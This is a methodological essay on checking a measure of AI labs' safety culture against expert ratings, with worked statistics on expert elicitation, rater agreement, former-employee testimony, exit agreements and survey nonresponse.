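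The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Five of the six are in the Index. AIWI says it doesn't compare or rank companies, so employees have one less reason to flatter their employer, but a researcher would have to ask for results by company and might not get them. Because AIWI has already supported the institute's work on whistleblowing policies and plans to publish a report on the survey, the findings could reach the Index's reviewers, after which they would no longer be useful as private evidence.

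Researchers should keep private evidence private until the raters have finished. The institute published its Summer 2026 grades in July, after the June 3 cutoff for evidence. A researcher on a similar timetable would finish the staff survey before the grades came out, so that employees couldn't echo them. The researcher would also deposit the scores, the rules for coding interviews, and the list of dropped items with a third party.

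Depositing the instrument's scores before seeing the expert grades prevents researchers from biasing the scores toward those grades, which they can do in good faith. A researcher who sees that the instrument ranks a lab four places above its grade will check that lab's data for mistakes more carefully than the data for labs where the two agree. But depositing the scores early doesn't solve the problem of shared sources. If the instrument and the reviewers both rely on the same article from March, their results aren't independent, regardless of which is finished first.

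### If culture causes the departures and leaks

People who design culture instruments have a good objection to dropping all these items. Staff often resign or talk to reporters because nobody inside would listen, so departures and leaks may be among the best evidence of culture that outsiders can get. A researcher who removes them loses that evidence and may then blame the instrument for a low correlation. Holding reputation constant can also remove evidence of culture, since a lab may have earned its reputation through its culture.

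Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar argument about countries. They say good government helps an economy grow, so accurate ratings *should* be related to growth. To support this, they added each country's growth over the previous 20 years to their critics' analysis. Long-run growth was related to government effectiveness in all five periods they tested, while recent growth still mattered in only one. Then they replaced their own indicator with a measure of civil service professionalism that their critics had praised as free of perception bias. It covered only 35 countries, but it showed the same link with long-run growth, which a halo in the ratings couldn't have produced.

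Suppose the objection is entirely correct for AI labs, and let $E$ be a lab's score for departures, with

$$E = 0.6C + 0.8N$$

where $N$ is everything else that affects departures, such as a competitor's job offers or a chance for staff to sell their shares. $N$ is standardized and unrelated to culture. With a correlation of 0.6 with culture, $E$ is a better measure than either $X$ or $Y$ was in the earlier example.

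If the instrument and the rating both consisted only of $E$, their correlation would be 1. If each used separate evidence of the same quality, the correlation would be only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The difference of 0.64 comes from $N$, the job offers and share sales. The correlation of 0.36 would be real evidence about culture, but the correlation of 1 would not, because any item correlates perfectly with itself.

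The objection is a good reason to keep departures and leaks in the instrument, but not in the comparison with the Index. A researcher can maintain two versions, a full one for assessing labs and a reduced one that omits these items for checking against the Index. The reduced version will be less reliable, so a weak correlation between it and the Index shouldn't count heavily against the full version. The alternative is to take the shared items out of the rating. The institute publishes no separate grade for reporting culture, so that would require new reviewers working from a different set of evidence.

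The claim that culture causes departures is also worth testing, much as Kaufmann and colleagues used the civil-service measure. The test would start with a confidential survey asking staff whether they can raise concerns, and then compare later departures across labs, or across teams within one large lab. If the places where staff say they can't raise concerns lose more of their safety researchers, departures probably carry information about culture. Comparing teams would be better because there are more of them than labs. The survey has to come first because the results of one taken after the resignations would be much harder to interpret, since the remaining staff might be describing how they felt when their colleagues left.

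## Collecting structured judgments from outside experts

A source audit can leave a researcher with very little independent evidence, because the published raters relied mostly on information that also went into the culture instrument. The researcher can instead recruit a new panel of experts and ask them about culture directly. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgments so that others can examine the bias and error in them. Scientists use it to estimate quantities such as sea-level rise when decisions must be made despite scarce data.

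### What earlier surveys asked about labs

Several expert surveys deal with AI labs, but none seems to have asked experts to rate the safety culture of named labs. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 51 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, which the researchers attributed partly to the abstract wording. Respondents who worked at labs agreed most, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.16 for academics. These answers are weak evidence of how labs behave, since an employee can strongly agree that labs should report incidents while her own lab conceals them.

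A successor survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Between 66% and 75% agreed that whistleblower protections would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. But the survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that labs would carry it out well, so its results don't account for the effect of a lab's culture.

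*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and judged governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with them. The experts didn't rate how well any lab meets that responsibility.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) came closer to assessing culture in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, because one of their seven criteria is whether the people who implement a lab's safety framework have the power to do so. They suggest applying the rubric through surveys, expert panels or audits, but illustrated it with made-up grades for five unnamed frameworks. SaferAI scored named companies on culture, but its researchers did so by reading the companies' frameworks. A researcher who wants a panel's judgment of culture will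 therefore have to design the study.

### Four protocols

*Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedures that health researchers use most, four of which could suit an expert panel on AI labs.

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again, without ever talking to one another. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts answer privately, discuss the question, and answer privately again. The Sheffield framework, or SHELF, also begins with private answers, but a facilitator then leads the group to a single answer. If the experts can't agree, they consider how a rational, impartial observer would describe the group's views. Cooke's classical model doesn't require discussion. It tests each expert on seed questions, whose answers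 the researcher knows or will soon know but the expert doesn't.

| Protocol | Dominance by one expert | Overconfidence | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts have no direct contact | Experts see how far others differ from them and can revise | Usually equal |
| IDEA | Experts rate privately before and after the discussion | Experts give a low and a high value before a best estimate, and state their confidence | Equal, or by seed questions |
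| SHELF | Experts start privately, but the group answer depends on a good facilitator | The facilitator questions each expert and explores differences | The group settles on one answer |
| Cooke's classical model | Experts need not meet | Seed questions measure it | By performance on seed questions |

IDEA is probably the best choice for rating labs. Evidence about culture is scattered, and an expert who watched one lab prepare a launch can answer questions that the writer of a summary wouldn't anticipate. SHELF would hide the disagreement that the researcher needs to measure. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends an IDEA-style procedure for judging research papers, a similar task because reviewers assess quality instead of estimating a number. The protocol has helped experts predict which research findings will replicate. This is encouraging, but those predictions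 can eventually be checked against replication results, and there will be no comparable way to check ratings of a lab's culture.

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. It assigns four roles: a problem owner, a coordinator, a facilitator and an analyst. One person can hold several roles, but whoever designed the culture instrument shouldn't be the facilitator, because they would find it hard not to steer the discussion towards the instrument's results.

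### Defining the trait and choosing the experts

The definition should be narrow enough that two experts picture the same kind of event. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes culture as a "permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it. For a lab, the researcher could ask whether the engineer with the broken evaluation can delay the launch and what happens to her if she tries. Experts should separately rate speaking up, managers' responses and the power to stop a launch, over a stated period such as the past 12 months. They should ignore published policies, benchmark results and lobbying.

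It also helps to ask experts about facts before asking for verdicts. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed about who is vulnerable to AI risks mainly because they interpreted the facts differently. Their disagreement about who is responsible was mainly about values, so more data wouldn't settle it. Asking "Does this lab have a good safety culture?" invites both kinds of disagreement.

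Jiang and colleagues advise asking doctors about quantities they encounter at work, such as how many of 20 patients would have a given outcome. An equivalent question for a lab would be, "Out of 20 engineers here who found a fault like this four days before a launch, how many would report it to someone who could delay the launch?" Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a best estimate, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies in that range.

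The researcher should choose experts by what they have observed rather than by their credentials. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly. Suitable experts might include outside testers who have worked with a lab's staff before a release, journalists who have interviewed many employees, and lawyers who have represented whistleblowers. People who assess safety culture at nuclear plants or airlines know less about AI but have seen both good and bad cultures. Each candidate should list their contact with every lab, including dates and how many people they dealt with. They should also go through the same conflict-of-interest checks as any other rater. Former employees need separate treatment because they have seen one lab from the inside.

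Recruiting experts will take more invitations than most researchers expect. Schuett and colleagues got replies from 55% of the experts they invited, and Saeri and colleagues from 20% of those invited directly or through colleagues. At those rates, a panel of ten requires between 18 and 51 invitations. The researcher should record why people decline. If those who know a lab best refuse because they depend on it for work, the remaining panel may be less informed and more hostile.

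### Masking the evidence

An evidence pack gives every expert the same material about a lab. It might contain the lab's whistleblowing policy, the terms that departing staff sign, a timeline of a disputed launch and extracts from interviews. The researcher should leave out any material that the culture instrument also uses, or checking the instrument against the panel's ratings will be circular.

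The pack should also omit the lab's name, products, executives and any famous event. Soares and colleagues describe availability bias, in which people judge probability by how easily an example comes to mind. An expert who remembers a scandal at one lab may rate everything there more harshly. Small details can also identify a lab. Anyone who follows the news would recognize Meta from a $50,000 fine for each breach of a non-disparagement agreement, but might not recognize it from "a large fine for each breach".

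Masking leaves out famous events, which may be the best evidence there is, and keeps experts from using the first-hand knowledge they were chosen for. The panel should therefore rate every lab twice, first from the masked pack and then with the name revealed. If a lab's rating rises after the reveal even among experts who have never dealt with it, the rise must come from its reputation or from public evidence that the pack left out. If the rating rises only among experts who know the lab, the rise is more likely to reflect something they saw.

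Before the researcher reveals the labs' identities, each expert should try to match the packs to the labs. With nine packs and nine names, someone matching them at random gets one right on average. If the experts average five correct matches, the masking has largely failed and the researcher should report that.

### Scales and vignettes

Words such as "good" and "adequate" invite experts to apply private standards. Alaga and colleagues define their grades by whether a framework "mostly", "partially" or "minimally" satisfies a criterion, and they concede that graders may struggle to tell the six levels apart. A behaviorally anchored scale describes what people do at each level. One for managers' responses to a late doubt about an evaluation could look like this:

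| Score | What usually happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The manager tells the employee to drop it, or the employee suffers for raising it |
| 2 | The manager listens, and nothing changes |
| 3 | The launch goes ahead unless the employee can prove that the result is wrong |
| 4 | Someone else checks the result before launch, but only if the schedule allows |
| 5 | The launch waits until someone shows that the result is sound |

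The researcher should test the scale by asking a few people to think aloud while they use it. Saeri and colleagues did this with six experts and found that $10 billion was too low a threshold for catastrophic financial loss, since some AI risks already cost more than that each year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the level below at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss didn't fit any level. A culture scale can easily develop the same kind of gap. For instance, its levels might not cover a manager who delays the launch and then sidelines the employee.

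Even with anchors, some experts will be stricter than others. Anchoring vignettes, which are short invented cases that every expert rates, show how strict each one is. They should be more mixed than the descriptions on the scale, as real cases are. Suppose two experts rate three vignettes and one lab:

| Case | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| A manager warns an engineer that her doubts are hurting morale | 1 | 2 |
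| A manager thanks her, launches on time and reruns the test a week later | 2 | 4 |
| A manager delays the launch but complains about it to the whole team | 4 | 5 |
| The lab | 2 | 4 |

The experts' raw ratings of the lab are two points apart, but both experts put it level with the middle vignette. Three vignettes give seven possible positions: below the worst, level with it, between it and the middle one, and so on up to above the best. Both experts therefore place this lab in the same position, the fourth.

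The correction assumes that experts understand the vignettes in the same way and apply the same standard to them as to real labs. It also fails if experts rank the vignettes differently. An expert who ranks the complaining manager below the one who launched on time has a different idea of good culture, which rescaling can't fix. The researcher should report how often experts' rankings differ.

### Two private ratings and a discussion

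Every expert should submit a first set of ratings privately, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. The facilitator then shows the group all the ratings without names and starts the discussion with the items on which ratings differ most. The discussion should bring out what each person knows that the others don't. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, describes a discussion in which participants clarified terms without seeking consensus. Their scores stayed anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

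The experts then rate again in private. The researcher averages the second ratings but should keep the first ones, because they show how much the discussion changed the experts' judgments. It is a good sign if the ratings moved closer together after someone produced new evidence, but if they moved towards the most famous expert's ratings, the first ratings are the better criterion.

The researcher should register the questions and the rule for combining ratings before contacting the experts, then publish every individual rating without the experts' names. If each expert has a random code that stays the same across labs and items, outsiders can test for agreement and for a halo effect. They can't do this with the Index's confidential grades.

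Keeping raters anonymous when publishing their ratings is harder with ten experts than with Saeri and colleagues' 272. If only one panelist has worked with both xAI and Mistral, a row with ratings for just those two labs identifies that person. The masked ratings are safer to publish in full because everybody rates every pack. For ratings of named labs, it may be necessary to publish only an average and a range. Schuett and colleagues' precautions are worth copying: they collected names and opinions in separate forms and withheld written comments and demographic details.

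### Cooke's score for ten seed questions

Unlike the other protocols, Cooke's classical model measures how well experts know the limits of their knowledge. For each seed question, the expert gives three numbers, called quantiles, that she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her judgments are well calibrated, the bins should contain the true answers 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, or an average of 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 answers over ten questions.

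The score compares the actual shares with these expected ones. As Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets it out, the researcher first calculates

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of seed questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fell in bin $k$, and $p_k$ is the share that should have. An empty bin adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $T$. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

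Suppose the true answers fall 3, 2, 2, 3 across one expert's bins. Six of the ten were outside her 90% ranges, so she is badly overconfident:

$$T = 20\left(2 \times 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.05} + 2 \times 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.45}\right) \approx 15.0$$

Her score is about 0.002. Another expert's answers fall 1, 4, 5, 0:

$$T = 20\left(0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.45}\right) \approx 1.5$$

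His score is about 0.68.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight, but anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. According to *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a twofold difference in informativeness is very noticeable. Yet even if the overconfident expert were twice as informative as her colleague and no cut-off applied, she would get only about 0.5% of the weight.

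Ten questions are too few to justify such a large penalty. If two of the second expert's answers had fallen in the outer bins, making his result 2, 3, 4, 1, his score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.31. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's criticism that ten seed questions can't establish whether an expert is calibrated. They calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

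### What could serve as seed questions about labs

*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that a seed question should be closely related to what the panel is judging, and that the researcher must know the answer or learn it during the study. Such questions are often easy to find in medicine. For example, Soares and colleagues describe a study that asked experts to forecast rates of antibiotic resistance and used ten rates from earlier years as seeds. Labs' safety culture has no earlier measurements to use in the same way, so every candidate seed question is a compromise.

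| Possible seed question | Why it might work | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 30 White House indicators did a lab meet? | The answer exists and few people remember it | It rewards experts who follow the labs' publications |
| How many days will outside testers get with a lab's next model? | Nobody outside knows yet, and a system card may reveal it | The lab may never publish it |
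| What share of a lab's staff said in a confidential survey that they could raise concerns? | It is very close to the trait | If the survey is the instrument under test, the weights favor experts who agree with it |
| What share of staff at an unnamed hospital or airline said the same? | It tests judgment about culture, and the labs' reputations can't affect it | Skill with hospitals may not carry over to labs |

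The first kind of question, about public facts, is the most tempting and the most harmful. Weighting experts by their answers to it would favor those who have absorbed the most news about labs, and their ratings are also the most likely to repeat that news. Questions about other industries are safer, if whoever holds the unpublished results will share them. Researchers could combine these with a few questions about labs' forthcoming disclosures.

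Seed questions should also be independent. A sudden price war could shorten testing at every lab, and an expert who hadn't foreseen it would get several questions wrong for the same reason. Calleo examined three studies with 18 to 21 seed questions each, many of them about the same quantity in different regions or years. He estimated that each set provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent questions, though the figures depended on how he modeled the relationships between questions.

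His simplest correction divides $T$ by the factor by which the questions overstate the evidence, which averaged 1.83 in a study of oil and economic growth. This raises the overconfident expert's score from 0.002 to 0.04 and her colleague's from 0.68 to 0.85. If their ranges were equally informative, the colleague's weight would then be about 20 times hers instead of almost 400 times.

### Whether performance weights work

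The early evidence for Cooke's weights came from an unfair test. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that Cooke and Goossens compared them with equal weights in 45 studies, but scored both on the seed questions used to set Cooke's weights. An expert who was merely lucky on those questions would have made the weights look good.

Eggstaff and colleagues ran a better test on 62 studies. They split each study's seed questions into two parts in every possible way, used one part to set the weights, and scored the result on the other. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, by researchers who had used the classical model to study sea-level rise, presents the results as clear support for the model. Calleo argues that splitting related questions at random weakens such tests, because both parts then share the same surprises,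 and experts who happened to foresee them can do well on both. He recommends keeping related questions together.

Results are less one-sided from a World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, which produced 112 overlapping panels. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, equal weights tended to be more statistically accurate, while performance weights gave much more informative answers. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases. Accuracy matters more for checking a culture instrument, because a narrow range in the wrong place could make a good instrument look bad.

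Other critics object that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule (one that rewards experts most for stating what they really believe). They also object that the weights depend on which seed questions the researcher picks. The weights can also reduce a panel to one or two people. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of the nine participants, both surgical residents, together received 93% of the weight. They may have deserved it, since senior experts aren't always better calibrated. Calleo describes a case that is harder to defend, in which all 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001 and one still got 98% of the weight.

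Equal weights are the safer choice for the main result when experts rate labs. Seed questions are still useful for showing experts how overconfident they are before they rate any labs. The researcher can also recalculate the results with performance weights, and if the labs' ranking changes, readers should see both versions.

### How much a panel's agreement is worth

The usual measure of agreement between raters on a numerical scale is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated rather than from the raters. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or higher is excellent.

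The ICC depends on which labs are in the study, so a low ICC for similar labs doesn't prove that the raters are bad. If the labs' true scores and the raters' errors each have a variance of 1, the ICC is 0.5. If the study covers only three leading labs whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, equally careful raters would produce an ICC of 0.2.

Experts can still disagree badly after careful preparation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI-written replies to people describing mental health problems. The psychiatrists used a detailed rubric with eight five-point scales, practiced together for 90 minutes and didn't know which AI model had written each reply. The intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.27.

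Much of the disagreement was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for making the AI's limits clear. Of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4 on that scale, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Vignettes could correct for strictness, but they can't recover distinctions that a rater doesn't make. Ratings of replies about suicide, the most serious cases, were among the least consistent, and varied more than ratings of replies about attention disorders.

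Interviews showed that the three applied different clinical philosophies. One looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third emphasized cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings gives a number that may represent nobody's judgment. Experts on labs could split similarly, with some looking for a willingness to stop launches and others for open argument. If they do, the researcher should report the two groups' ratings separately.

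Ratings for the severity of possible harm and for its likelihood correlated at 0.91, which also suggests a halo effect, since these are different questions. The direction of the harm scales is unclear, because the paper's methods describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but its results treat a high harm score as more harm. A culture panel's forms should state which end of the scale is good for every item.

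Three psychiatrists can't show how experts on AI labs would behave, but 0.27 is a sensible figure to plan for. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where $r$ is the reliability of one. For three raters this gives 0.53, which matches what Jafari and colleagues found. For seven, it gives

$$R_7 = \frac{7 \times 0.27}{1 + 6 \times 0.27} \approx 0.72,$$

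which counts as good.

Experts on AI labs read the same newspapers, though, and often know one another. If their errors correlate at $\rho$, the effective number of raters is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, seven raters provide as much information as $7/4 = 1.75$ independent raters, and the reliability of their average is only 0.39. Adding more raters barely helps, because even an unlimited number would provide no more information than two independent ones.

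An agreement statistic won't detect this problem, and the shared error will make the panel look more reliable. Suppose culture accounts for 27% of the variation in each expert's ratings, and the other 73% is error that correlates at 0.5 between experts. Any two experts' ratings will then correlate at $0.27 + 0.73 \times 0.5 \approx 0.635$. A researcher who took that as the reliability of one rater would calculate a reliability of 0.92 for the average of seven, when the true figure is 0.39.

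Finding experts with different sources is therefore a better use of money than enlarging the panel. If masked packs and a more varied panel reduced the correlation between errors from 0.5 to 0.2, the same seven people would be as informative as 3.2 independent raters. Nobody can calculate that correlation from the ratings alone, because experts may agree either because they are right or because they share an error. The best evidence of shared error is the experts' lists of their contacts with each lab and the reasons they give for their ratings. If five of the seven cite the same newspaper article, the researcher should treat them as close to one rater on that point.

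## Using former employees as raters

Outside experts mostly know a lab from what it publishes and what reporters find out. A former employee may have worked beside an engineer whose evaluation was broken, and can report who objected to a launch, what the manager replied, whether the launch date changed, and whether the objector was still invited to meetings a month later. But people who leave a lab differ from those who stay, and only some of them will talk, so researchers have to work out whom the answers represent before using them to check a measure of safety culture.

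### What former staff know and how it ages

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In his resignation thread, which appears in Turkish in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the risks to civilization. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks but feel they have to get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he also said executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and voice them in private.

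An outsider could hardly have observed any of this, and it is rare to have one person judge two labs by the same standard. But the thread doesn't describe a launch or an objection that a manager dismissed. Coxon is a good witness to what researchers at the two labs believe. He may know much less about launch decisions, since people who train models don't necessarily attend release meetings.

His resignation was also mainly a judgment about the industry's situation, though it is easy to misread as a verdict on Anthropic's culture. He left because he had come to think that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Somebody could hold that view while working at a lab with an excellent safety culture. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's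 *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Coxon joined Anthropic earlier in 2026, so he can describe at most about eight months there, and his knowledge of OpenAI ends when he left. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by June 2024, so when he testified about AI companies to the New York City Council on October 5, 2026, his experience there was at least 28 months old.

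At that hearing, former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture, while current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta stressed their focus on safety (KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026)). Neither group was a fair sample, because the former employees were already public critics and the companies sent people such as OpenAI's head of policy development. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them. The testimony also doesn't help rank the labs, since Coxon described them all the same way, telling the council that "the companies" run on a mindset of "move fast, break things, fix them later".

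### Terms that keep leavers quiet

The best-documented obstacle to hearing from former staff is OpenAI's old exit agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post, explains that since at least 2017 the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned), often worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. The post estimates that more than 500 former employees might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being released from the agreement.

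If a researcher had surveyed former employees of several labs in early 2024, OpenAI's might have complained less than the others because they weren't allowed to. OpenAI would then have scored better because of a practice that any measure of safety culture ought to penalize.

The news site Vox exposed the agreement in May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity, though Gizmodo reports that leaked documents suggest he and other executives had approved it. Within days, the company told former staff that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and never would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also released most of them from the ban on criticism. The exceptions were people whose agreement bound both sides, according to a company statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI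 releases former employees from controversial exit agreements*.

Release didn't make everyone free to talk. In a comment on the forum post, one former employee explained that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so he or she had to ask for permission to say so. Another, who had moved to METR, had never worried about losing equity and gave three other reasons why people keep quiet:

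- confidentiality agreements cover whatever they saw at work
- labs can informally punish critics, for instance by making life harder for their former colleagues
- many researchers want to be neutral experts, not campaigners

All three would still apply at a lab that had never used a non-disparagement clause.

Anthropic also had such clauses, on milder terms. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US, and was now removing them. Someone who had signed one replied that it explicitly prohibited any mention of the agreement, and that Anthropic had since lifted it. Meta's agreement with its former director shows that these terms haven't disappeared from the industry.

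The exit agreements had recently become news when 13 current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024. They asked labs to stop banning criticism about risk, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organization, and to support open criticism. They also asked labs not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

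The signatures are more useful to a researcher than the demands. Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the seven former ones, while Neel Nanda, then at Google DeepMind, used his name. This fits the signers' statement that some of them feared retaliation. However, a letter like this usually spreads among friends, which could explain why so many signers came from one lab. The letter also gives no dated example of a lab ignoring a concern, so it is more useful for choosing whom to interview than as a rating.

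### Who leaves and who agrees to speak

Even if every former employee spoke freely and truthfully, their answers could mislead. Suppose 100 people at a lab raise a safety concern in one year. Managers deal properly with 80 of them and brush off the other 20. Ten of those 20 then leave, but only four of the 80 do. A researcher who interviewed all 14 leavers would find that managers had brushed off 71% of them, compared with 20% of everyone who raised a concern.

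Other pressures can lead former employees to rate a lab too favorably. Those who still own shares lose money if its reputation collapses, and those with friends there may not want to embarrass them. A dismissed employee may instead hold a grudge, but if the lab dismissed them for raising a concern, that grudge is evidence about its safety culture.

A former employee's next job can also bias their ratings. While Coxon worked at Anthropic, any criticism he made of OpenAI would have made his new employer look better. The forum post on OpenAI's exit agreements lists former staff who had gone on to senior jobs at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and at the US and British AI safety institutes. They understand evaluations better than almost anyone, but their organizations need the labs' cooperation, which gives them a reason to decline an interview or soften their answers. A former employee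 who now campaigns for regulation has the opposite incentive. The researcher should record each person's shares, new employer and reason for leaving, then check whether the ratings vary with these factors.

### What employer reviews reveal about volunteers

Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate companies from one to five stars, is a cheap source of former employees' opinions. The ratings cover the whole job, so a lab that pays well could score highly even if its managers ignore doubts about a launch. The reviewers are also mostly volunteers, and there is good research on how that affects ratings.

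Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, recruited 639 US workers through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some had to rate their main employer or lose their 20-cent payment, while others could choose. When nobody offered anything extra, two-thirds of those with a choice gave a rating. They averaged about 3.45 stars, compared with 4.02 among those who had to answer, a gap of 0.57. (The paper's text puts the volunteers' average at 2.30, apparently because it counts everyone who declined as zero stars.)

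The gap is probably too large to be entirely due to who volunteered. The missing third would have had to average about 5.2 stars on a five-star scale to raise the overall average from 3.45 to 4.02. Either chance played some part, since the comparison involves only 90 ratings, or people rate more generously when they have to answer.

Paying people an extra 15 cents raised participation from 66.7% to 83.9% and cut the gap to about 0.29 stars, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size. Telling people that their review would help others choose a job worked about as well, but it also lowered ratings by about a third of a star among participants who had no choice. The gap closed only because the appeal also attracted more satisfied volunteers.

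Evidence from Glassdoor itself is less consistent, and two studies disagree on whether voluntary reviews are higher or lower on average than prompted ones. The site asks some visitors to contribute a review before they can read more, which lets researchers compare the two kinds. In 188,623 reviews from 2013 to 2016, Marinescu and colleagues found that voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. Their average was 0.035 stars higher. *Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017), a study by Glassdoor's own economist, used more than 116,000 reviews from the same years and found that prompting cut the share of one-star reviews by 3.6 points and of five-star reviews by 2.1. These figures imply that the average voluntary review was about 0.06 stars lower.

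Volunteers therefore tend to hold stronger opinions, but we can't predict whether they will make an employer look better or worse. Even small differences can change a ranking. For example, consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the voluntary ones. The larger Glassdoor study and the experiment both covered only people's current jobs, so neither measures how former employees differ. Equity and exit agreements could well make the problem worse among people who have left AI labs.

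### What 30 answers out of 200 can prove

Suppose 200 people left a lab over two years and 30 of them answered a survey. Nine of the 30, or 30%, said it was safe to raise concerns. The true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 4.5% (9/200), if none of the other 170 would have agreed, to 89.5% (179/200), if all of them would have.

In general, if a share $r$ of leavers respond and a share $p$ of respondents agree, the true share $\theta$ lies in the range

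$$rp \le \theta \le rp + (1-r).$$

The width of the range is the share of people who didn't answer, here 85 percentage points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for nine out of 30 is much narrower, from about 14% to 46%. But that interval is valid only if the 30 respondents were a random draw from the 200, and they were people who chose to respond.

The same reasoning shows when two labs can be ranked. If both have the response rate $r$ and their respondents' answers differ by $d$, the two ranges separate only when

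$$r > \frac{1}{1+d}.$$

A survey might find that 70% of respondents from one lab and 30% from the other say that concerns were safe to raise. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, this shows a difference between the labs only if more than 71% of each lab's former employees responded. If fewer than half responded at each lab, even a unanimous yes from one and a unanimous no from the other would not show a difference without such assumptions.

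These bounds are deliberately pessimistic, since it's hard to believe that all 170 former employees who didn't reply think alike. But a researcher who wants a narrower range should get it by collecting more data. They could pick 40 of the 170 at random and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls and proper payment. Suppose 32 reply and 20 of those say concerns were safe to raise. The share of the 40 who hold that view is then between 20/40 (50%) and 28/40 (70%), depending on the eight who still didn't answer. If the same range holds for all 170, between 85 and 119 of them hold that view. Adding the original nine gives 94 to 128 out of 200, or 47% to 64%.

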